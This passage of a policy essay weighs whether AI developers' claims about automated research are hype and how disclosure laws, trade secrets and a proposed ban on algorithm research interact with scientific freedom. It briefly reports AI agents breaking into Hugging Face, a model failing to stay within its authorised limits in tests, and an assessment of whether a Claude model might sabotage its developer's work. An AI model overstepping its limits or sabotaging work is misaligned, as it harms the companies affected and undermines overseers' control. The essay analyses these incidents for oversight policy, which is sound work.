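Anthropic did not always exaggerate. METR judged that the company's August risk report understated how much its research had accelerated. Anthropic had already submitted its draft filing by then, so if it were simply hyping its progress, the report should have overstated the acceleration. Its incentives probably differ between documents, since a high rating in a risk report can oblige the company to add safeguards and a bold forecast in an essay does not. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic also played down the danger in the S-1 to sound like a normal company.

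In June, The Economist asked what market leader would not want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it also thought that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere (the article was republished in Hindustan Times as *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*). By September Anthropic's lead was less clear. Mowshowitz describes a third quarter in which it struggled against OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra had impressed people. But a company that has fallen behind also benefits when the leader slows down. Anthropic would therefore have had a commercial reason to call for a slower pace whatever its position, which does not establish whether the call was sincere.

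The conditions Anthropic attached to its call for a slowdown are more informative. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Its current policy separates the plans it will carry out alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that responsible developers who stopped while others continued would lose the ability to do safety research. This is a serious reason, but it also means that the call requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals agree. Noah Giansiracusa, the sceptic who saw no real cause for concern, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

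According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could choose to slow down even if other investors objected.

### Whether Anthropic wants rules that hurt its rivals

President Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly enforced, according to WLRN. He meant to dismiss the calls for regulation, but his question is also a reason to doubt that companies seek such rules to protect themselves from competitors, as the theory of regulatory capture holds.

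The weakness in his argument is that companies can ask for rules that they can survive and their rivals cannot, as Philip Morris's opponents alleged. Anthropic has not asked for rules that would ruin it, either. It has offered to accept embedded evaluators and to slow down if the rest of the industry does. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the familiar complaint that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position or slow his competitors, and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Lawmakers can look at what Amodei's company has lobbied for, but they cannot settle that disagreement by studying his character.

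The Future of Life Institute complains that Anthropic would not back SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, until legislators had removed key provisions. It also says that experts criticised the company's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, for weakening the states' own efforts. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork would have reason to ask for strict rules, but the institute describes a company trying to limit its own obligations. If that description is accurate, Anthropic's influence on legislation is still a problem, but it is likely to lead to weak regulation of every large developer rather than heavy regulation that only the largest can afford.

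### Decisions that cost money

Decisions that hurt a company's business are better evidence of what it believes than its essays are. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The timing was bad for business, because OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers. It had been telling those investors that its growth accelerated after the launch of the previous model.

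These decisions suggest that OpenAI took the danger seriously, or at least feared that another incident would damage its reputation. They are not evidence that AI research is accelerating, because a model can exceed its limits without having helped to build anything.

Some individuals have also acted against their own interests. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, and the listing two months later created thousands of millionaires on paper. In July employees of competing AI companies signed a joint letter about the risks. Some signatories later endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would halt their employers' largest projects.

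An engineer at OpenAI gains nothing when Claude sounds more powerful, so a plan to raise Anthropic's share price cannot explain that support. General enthusiasm for AI could explain some of it, since people who believe in the technology's power are more likely to work on it, and sincere people can be mistaken. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. That mixture fits the evidence better than pure cynicism does.

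### Which claims outsiders have checked

The accuracy of Anthropic's claims doesn't depend on whether its leaders are sincere. The table compares the company's evidence with what outsiders have found.

| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | Its own count of lines | No independent count |
| Claude leads 26% of the company's research | Ratings by Claude models | No independent rating |
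| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | Internal test scores and records | METR reached this estimate itself, but with data that Anthropic supplied |
| Claude can work alone on long, well-specified tasks | Its models' results on METR's tests | METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of its tests |
| Claude's research judgement is improving | 129 selected moments, with Claude as the judge | Human experts rejected both papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Kirgis and colleagues |
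| AI will probably be able to build its successor by the end of 2028 | Clark's forecast | Nobody can check it yet |

Outsiders have therefore confirmed most about what Claude can do and how fast it is improving, and least about how much of the research it directs. The forecast of full automation attracts the most attention but has the least support. Lawmakers can rely partly on METR to assess the pace of research, but they depend much more on Anthropic's own judgement to assess the prospect of full automation.

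Even the best outside evidence is not completely independent. Salvaggio describes METR as an organisation with close ties to the industry it monitors. METR's verdict on the August risk report suggests it is willing to criticise the companies it studies, but it may still miss problems if a company does not share the relevant records.

### Rules that depend on a developer's word

Lawmakers could write a rule that takes developers' claims at face value, for example by imposing extra duties on any company that declares it has reached a certain level of automation. A company that needed investors could then make the declaration early and advertise its new legal status, while one that wanted to avoid the duties could wait. Anthropic's position changed considerably within three months. In August it did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, and by 10 November it was reportedly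 treating its acceleration threshold as met. Companies acting in good faith could disagree with outsiders this much, so a rule that relied on such declarations would be unreliable even if nobody tried to exploit it.

The hype objection is strong against this kind of rule, and also against a law justified only by what developers say about themselves. It is much weaker against a rule that requires outside auditors to measure every developer above a certain size using the same methods. Investors would learn only that a company subject to that rule was large. Start-ups would be exempt until they grew, so the cost of an audit would not keep them out of the market. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill that House members introduced in July, would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN.

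The auditors would need more power than METR had at Anthropic. They would need to be free to choose which records to inspect and which employees to interview, because a company that selects the evidence can influence the result without saying anything false. Public funding would also make them less dependent on the companies' goodwill. A government could still appoint weak auditors, or ones who hoped to work for a developer, so the arrangement would make exaggeration harder but not impossible.

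Sceptics also have reason to want such measurements. If Higgins is right, auditors would find much less acceleration than Anthropic has claimed, and the company would have to explain the difference to its shareholders. US law already allows investors to sue over materially false statements in an S-1, but without outside measurements they would struggle to prove that a statement about the pace of the company's research was false.

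## Trade secrets and laws that reach a company's internal research

An outsider who measures how fast an AI company is improving its models has to use records that the company keeps secret from competitors. In return for access to such records at Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could describe some redactions only loosely, because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect.

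Anthropic left in the benchmark comparison and the mention of three unreleased models, though The Indian Express reports that the codenames Anthropic gave METR were not the ones the company uses internally. Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen and the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic's research has sped up, but can check very little of the evidence on whether the speedup will continue.

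### How a trade secret becomes a safety claim

One of Sam McCandlish's two reasons for the redactions is commercial sensitivity, which is an ordinary trade-secret claim. If the details get out, the company loses an advantage it paid for. Lawmakers often decide that the public's need to know outweighs a private loss like this.

His other reason is that the details could show rivals how to go faster. If other developers copied whatever is driving the acceleration, the harm would fall on everyone, not just Anthropic, and compensating Anthropic would not repair it. People who share METR's concern about the pace therefore have their own reason to want the details kept secret.

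This is a good argument against publication, but a company that makes it must also accept some other conclusions. The argument assumes that AI-driven acceleration is real and dangerous, so a developer that dismisses the danger as speculative cannot use it. If the details are dangerous for a rival to have, they are also dangerous if stolen, which strengthens the case for a legal duty to protect them. The argument also applies only to readers who might use the information to build models, which regulators do not do.

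Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company redacted something to protect its commercial value or to avoid speeding up rivals' research, because the method that speeds up research the most is also worth the most money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's assessment, gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. The two reasons can be separated only in cases such as an analysis showing that a company had wasted much of its computing power on failed experiments, which investors would want to know about but which would do little to help a rival go faster.

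In late November the British House of Commons committee on business and technology asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for the same two reasons as McCandlish, but accepted that withholding the text made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He recognised the case against publication but argued that it did not rule out "confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee", and asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December.

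Byrne is right up to a point. Politicians do not build AI models, so the danger of accelerating rivals justifies withholding the document from them only if they would publish or lose it. That concern has some basis, since parliamentary committees normally publish the evidence they receive, but White did not raise it. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would raise the same question about a legally enforceable request.

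### What a regulator would need to know

A regulator trying to judge how far AI is accelerating a company's research would need, at a minimum, four facts.

One trade secret is how the company divides its computing power between final training runs, experiments and running AI agents. The economic models need this figure, but no company publishes it. Disclosing it would reveal the company's research strategy to competitors. If the fastest-improving developer disclosed that it had moved 40% of its research compute to agents, for example, its rivals could do the same without paying for the trials that led to that decision.

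The total share of work that AI has automated is less secret because Anthropic publishes its own estimate. The breakdown by task is the valuable part, since it would show a rival which jobs agents can already handle and which still need people.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency measure how much less computing power a company needs to get the same result. Rivals can't learn the method from this number, but they can learn that a better method exists and roughly how valuable it would be to find. Knowing this can help them. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with little explanation of how it had trained the model, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparable one about four months later. DeepSeek may have started earlier, so the example is only suggestive. METR also saw which employees Anthropic credited with particular gains, and recruiters at other companies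 would pay well for that list.

Finally, a regulator would need to know when the company starts using a new model internally, which teams get it and what it may do without supervision, because these decisions mark when one model begins to help build the next. The same details also reveal how strong an unreleased product is and when customers might expect it. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, someone who knew this in advance could also profit by trading them.

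Most of this information is numbers and dates, whereas McCandlish wanted to protect "exactly what is driving the speedup". A regulator could collect the numbers without learning the company's methods. But the numbers can't show whether a gain came from AI or from a better training method, so someone outside the company would still have to examine the methods. An auditor could do this by reading the records on the company's premises without taking a copy.

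### What existing laws demand

California, New York and the European Union have rules that affect frontier developers' internal work. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses much the same approach. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

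| Rule | Date of effect | Duties concerning internal use | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Publish a plan that covers catastrophic risk from internal use; send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months | The company may redact what it publishes; the summaries are exempt from public-records requests |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California's | Largely follows California's |
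| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks during the development of models meant for the market; the Act mostly leaves purely internal models alone | Full reports go to the EU's AI Office in confidence; the public gets summaries without sensitive commercial information |

SB 53 already allows for both of McCandlish's reasons. It lets a company redact published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. The weakness is that the company itself decides what to redact and nobody routinely reviews the redactions, although the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a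 violation.

None of these rules routinely requires companies to disclose the four facts. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with biological or similar weapons, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades its developer's control. Faster research isn't on that list, so a company whose research pace doubled would have to tell California only if the company itself concluded that the doubling raised one of those dangers.

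The EU code comes closest to treating research automation as a separate risk. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers must consider when they look for serious risks. But the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the market, and it largely exempts a model that a company uses only for its own processes. Anthropic's three unreleased models could speed up its research for months before any EU duty applied to them. Once a company prepares a model for sale, though, the code also covers the model's earlier development.

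New York's law goes further than California's in one respect by creating an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. The office could later ask for more detailed figures without a new statute.

Britain has no equivalent. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, Byrne's committee found that the government's AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims and pause risky training. The committee itself had difficulty getting one document from Anthropic, which fairly illustrates the problem.

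The trade-secret objection is weak against current laws because they require summaries that companies write themselves. It would be stronger against a law that required companies to disclose their compute split or efficiency figures, and companies would probably raise it in US courts.

### Trade secrets as property

The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides for sale. A 1978 amendment let the agency use one company's data when judging another's application and publish some of the health and safety results. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

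The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, because their value lies in the owner's ability to exclude others from them. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law promised to keep such data secret, so the agency would be taking property, and would owe compensation, if it broke that promise. The Court found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew that the agency might use and publish them and chose to submit them anyway in exchange for permission to sell.

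Under the decision, lawmakers may demand trade secrets as a condition of selling a dangerous product if they are open about how the secrets will be used. If they promise confidentiality, they must keep the promise or compensate the owner. Because the usual remedy is compensation, an owner who can sue for it generally can't block the law itself.

Internal research doesn't fit this bargain well. Monsanto received a licence to sell in return for its data. A company that uses a model only for its own research isn't asking the government for anything, so a law that forced it to publish its methods would look more like a plain seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court also stressed that the Monsanto case involved dangerous pesticides, and that the right to sell ordinary produce is not a special favour from the state. A government defending an AI law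 would therefore have to argue that frontier models are dangerous in a similar way, and the summer's break-ins by AI agents would give it some evidence.

Tobacco companies won a similar dispute over a Massachusetts law that required them to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. In 2002 a federal appeals court held in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* that the law was an unconstitutional taking. The companies were already giving the federal government ingredient lists in confidence, so the threat to the value of their recipes came from possible publication. A law that sends figures to a regulator that must keep them secret leaves most of a trade secret's value intact.

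### Disclosure as compelled speech

Companies can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. US courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business state plain facts about what it sells, such as a price or an ingredient, but much stricter about laws that make it give an opinion on a contested subject.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the legal difficulty. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it considered a law requiring online businesses to write assessments of how their services might harm children. The state would see the assessments only on request and the public would not see them, but the court still thought the requirement was probably unconstitutional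 because it made companies form and record opinions about harmful content.

Confidentiality may therefore answer the property argument but not the speech argument. Requiring a developer to predict whether its research might cause a catastrophe compels an opinion, whereas requiring it to report how many chips ran AI agents last quarter compels a factual statement, more like a tax return. *NetChoice* concerned content that people read online, so a court might not extend it to AI safety assessments. Even so, a drafter worried about litigation has reason to require numbers rather than written assessments, and numbers also make it harder for a company to be evasive.

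### xAI's suit over training data

A challenge to California's AB 2013 combines both arguments. The law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Unlike SB 53, it has no provision that lets companies redact trade secrets.

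xAI sued in federal court at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets were trade secrets that would show rivals what their own collections lacked, that the law compelled speech, and that its wording was too vague to follow.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets in general and hypothetical terms and had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, but it suggests that a developer will have to identify the particular fact whose disclosure would hurt it. Courts can hear such evidence under seal, so a developer can do this without making the secret public.

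AB 2013 requires publication on a website, which makes it harder to defend against the property argument than a rule requiring only confidential reports. If California wins the suit, such a rule would look fairly safe from that argument. If xAI wins, the question would remain open, because a court could object to publication and still accept a private report.

### Whether a confidential report stays confidential

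Supporters of oversight reply to the trade-secret objection that a company can share information with a regulator without making it public. Companies accept this in other settings. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept Anthropic's draft S-1 private for months. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. The reply holds only if the secrets stay with the regulator.

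Regulators do not always keep companies' confidential information secure. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, took unpublished earnings statements and traded on them for more than $4 million, according to charges that US authorities brought in 2019. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

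Companies' own documents leak too, as Anthropic's 2023 presentation to investors did, so the objection depends on how much risk a regulator would add. A regulator that held only totals would add little, because a thief would gain much less from learning how one company divides its compute than from stealing its training code. Collecting detailed methods from every developer in one place would add a lot, but a regulator can avoid that by reading sensitive records on the company's own machines. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that under an arrangement from October, six METR employees work with Anthropic's hardware and office space, while model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material stay off limits.

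Encryption doesn't protect secrets that people remember. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies fear that embedded evaluators will take what they learn to competitors. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

This fear is partly overstated. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers already move between AI companies with everything they remember, and Anthropic has thousands of employees while METR has six. However, one evaluator might see inside several companies, which an ordinary employee rarely does. A waiting period before evaluators could join a developer would help, but it would also make them harder to hire, since the few people with the right skills can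 earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

Regulatory capture is the most serious difficulty, and confidentiality makes it worse. If a regulator becomes too friendly with the companies it oversees, outsiders usually find out by comparing its decisions with the evidence, which they can't do when the evidence is secret. Companies' control over access also gives them leverage before anyone becomes corrupt. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their account.

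Bargaining has somewhat improved the terms for evaluators. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It said it could only require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could dispute in public. Newer evaluators still need Anthropic's approval to publish. A statute could give every evaluator METR's terms, so that a company could no longer reward evaluators it found agreeable.

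Another objection to secrecy applies even if the regulator is perfectly honest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote in a personal capacity that the science of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled methods of measurement. If a few officials and auditors see the evidence and everyone else sees only a verdict, other researchers can't find the mistakes or improve the methods. Her argument is stronger for AI than for bank supervision, where inspectors apply rules that accountants worked out in public over many decades.

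Cotra's argument supports publishing as much as possible, but it doesn't refute the roadmap argument, because some details might both help scientists and speed up rivals. Someone has to decide case by case what to publish, and the company is the least suitable judge. Outside review has a precedent. In March, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and publicly assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. That review was voluntary, and METR could only comment. A regulator with the same access could overrule a redaction, subject to appeal in a closed court.

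Publishing confidential evidence after a delay would settle many of the remaining disputes. AI methods age quickly, so an efficiency figure from 2024 is of little use to a competitor in 2027. Outside researchers could still use it to check whether the regulator had interpreted the evidence correctly and whether the secret had been worth keeping.

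## A proposal to ban AI algorithm research, and scientific freedom

Disclosure laws leave a company free to research whatever it likes, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop some research. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They call for a worldwide halt that would cover research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms and make it illegal to publish such algorithms.

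### Why they want to stop algorithm research

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so governments could try to prevent superintelligence by controlling the chips. Better algorithms would weaken that control because they let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's website, gives the example of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and made it practical to train useful AI on commercial hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if later discoveries let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, any controls would have to become burdensome and would fail sooner.

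MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that shows how this would happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored group could hardly exceed the limit.

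However, if algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, four years from now the same 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^24-operation model in about nine days, and a single chip could do it in about five months. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

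They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exemptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars, but expect them to be somewhat broad within AI. The restrictions could end once, for example, researchers had a record of solving AI safety problems for several years.

This argument requires only that algorithms keep getting more efficient and that AI above some level of ability be catastrophic. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so a low value of r would not refute it. The dispute about computing power is more relevant, because if useful experiments need many chips, controls on chips would already slow the discovery of better algorithms, and a research ban would add little.

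The transformer is evidence that researchers may not need many chips. Its inventors trained their best translation model in three and a half days on eight chips, each much weaker than an H100. A similar discovery could therefore happen under chip controls alone. But the transformer also shows how hard it would be to write a narrow ban. Its inventors were trying to improve machine translation, and an official reading their paper in 2017 would have had little reason to stop the work.

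### The charge of excessive state power

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this charge in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* They argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that bans on chemical weapons and treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism. The treaty they propose would also bar governments from building superintelligence, so it would not simply transfer the technology from companies to states. They add that a ban would be less invasive now, while AI development needs huge data centres, than in ten years, when a laptop might be enough.

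This is a good answer about chips, which inspectors can find and count, but it is less convincing about ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms, and that some might share results through underground networks. They want police and intelligence agencies to pursue those networks as seriously as they would pursue someone enriching uranium in a garage. They guess that making publication illegal would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, but give no evidence for the figure.

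An earlier attempt to control algorithms had limited success. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software, and the government investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program, PGP, appeared on the internet. PGP spread worldwide anyway. His supporters also exported its code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and scanned it abroad. A complete ban with heavy penalties would deter more people than those export rules did, but it would require more surveillance.

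Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That comparison favours the ban only if superintelligence is fairly close and somebody could control it.

Research automation creates another problem for enforcement. The draft treaty relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the technology. But an existing AI model could do some of this research for someone without those skills. Efficiency is easy to measure, and agents have already beaten a human baseline at training a small model quickly. Inspectors checking whether chips were training a model or running one could also mistake a model designing algorithms for ordinary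 use.

Scher and colleagues anticipated that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Since the treaty appeared in November 2025, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen sharply, by the company's measure. The claim that a ban would intrude little is therefore becoming harder to defend.

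### Publishing a method

A ban on algorithm research could forbid people to publish a method, run experiments on it, or let an AI system run the experiments. The case for freedom is strongest for publishing, because a paper harms nobody until someone acts on it, and other scientists need to read it to find its mistakes. Of the three, US law also protects publishing most strongly, partly because of two cases about encryption.

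As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in less than four printed pages of source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners might see it.

Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in his favour by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens and that courts presume to be unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.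 There was no deadline for deciding an application referred to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

The judges also wrote that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". An algorithm ban would also aim to stop the flow of scientific ideas.

The judges did not hold that all software is speech, however, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the binary digits that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the larger group never ruled.

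The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached a more durable decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing such code, but said the electronic version needed a licence. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

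Junger's victory was partial. The court said that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms it cited were "real, not merely conjectural". Because the rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid. Later courts have often accepted restrictions on code because of what it does. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

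*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to a law that would classify AI research as the United States classifies nuclear research, and concludes that enforcing it would probably be a prior restraint. The government would then have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, concedes this despite wanting research restrictions. On its page for the paper, MIRI describes the analysis as a starting point for future work because the subject lies outside its team's expertise.

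The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher point out that the judge already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas nobody had demonstrated that AI could cause comparable destruction.

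AI agents have since broken into real companies, but that would hardly help the government stop a particular paper. The case for the ban rests on hundreds of small improvements that together cut the cost of training by a factor of three each year. The legal test is about the effects of a single publication, and one improvement among hundreds will rarely cause immediate disaster.

A criminal law that punished publication afterwards might fare slightly better in court, because it wouldn't be a prior restraint. It would still target speech for its content, so the government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist organisations, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof of an imminent attack. But that case concerned direct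 help, and the Court noted that people could still speak independently in the organisations' favour. A journal article addressed to everyone is more like that independent speech.

### Running an experiment

Experiments have a weaker claim to protection than speech because they are acts that can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to experiment, and governments restrict experiments to protect patients, animals and the public. Running a program to train a model also communicates nothing to anyone. The Bernstein majority protected code as text for human readers, not as something that operates a machine.

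Freedom of thought would mean little, though, if scientists could write down an idea but never test it. Banning an experiment that is harmless in itself, only to keep people from learning the result, is close to banning the knowledge. Most small AI experiments are harmless in themselves. Training a toy model on a laptop endangers nobody, and Yudkowsky and Soares would object to it only because of what others might later build with the result.

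European law gives experiments more explicit protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", although legislators may set proportionate limits. The AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

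The pre-market exemption depends on the stage of the work, regardless of who does it. It covers a student's small experiment and thousands of AI agents working on a company's unreleased model, at least until the company prepares the model for sale. Europe therefore extends scientific freedom to much of the activity that worries supporters of regulation, although a company's secret research adds far less to public knowledge than a student's published thesis.

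The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local governments to limit people's private use of computing for lawful purposes only when the limit is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this test, known as strict scrutiny, is the highest standard courts use. The act's definition of computing resources includes algorithms and machine learning. Montana was the first US state to pass such a law.

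The act would not stop the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because it does not override federal law. Even within Montana, it protects only lawful purposes, and a court might have to decide whether the state could avoid the test by first outlawing some kind of research. The act protects property as well as expression, so it could benefit a company's data centre as much as a scientist's computer. Like the EU exemptions, it does not distinguish between experiments that people run and experiments that AI runs.

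### Letting an AI run the experiments

Scientific freedom protects people's interest in finding things out and the public's interest in what it may learn from them. Both interests are weaker when an AI system chooses a change to a training method, writes the code and runs the test, and the company keeps the results secret, because no person is pursuing the question in any detail and the public learns nothing.

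A scientist who asks an AI agent to test her own hypothesis is using an instrument, as an astronomer uses a telescope, and her claim to scientific freedom is nearly as strong as if she had written the code herself. That claim weakens as she does less to choose the question and understand the answer, and as the number of experiments grows beyond what she could read.

Much the same is true in law. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with AI, but not to give the AI speech rights of its own. Judges have said little so far. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the parties then settled. He argues that the First Amendment does protect many chatbot outputs.

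Even if Lyons is right, his argument would help an automated research loop only a little, because much of the loop's code passes from a model to a computer without anyone reading it, whereas a chatbot's answer reaches a reader. Bernstein and Junger won because programmers use source code to communicate with one another. If developers' staff stop reading what their agents write, as reviewers began to do at the company that He and colleagues studied, that reason for protecting the code will weaken.

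Companies could argue instead that the model itself is protected expression. Mark and Scher doubt this because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are unreadable to people and resemble object code. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the court expressly left that question open. The issue remains unsettled and is the subject of Trevino and Nikolich's *Securing the Weights* (2026). *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replies that governments already regulate many activities that are at least as much like speech as an AI model is.

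### What secrecy would do to knowledge

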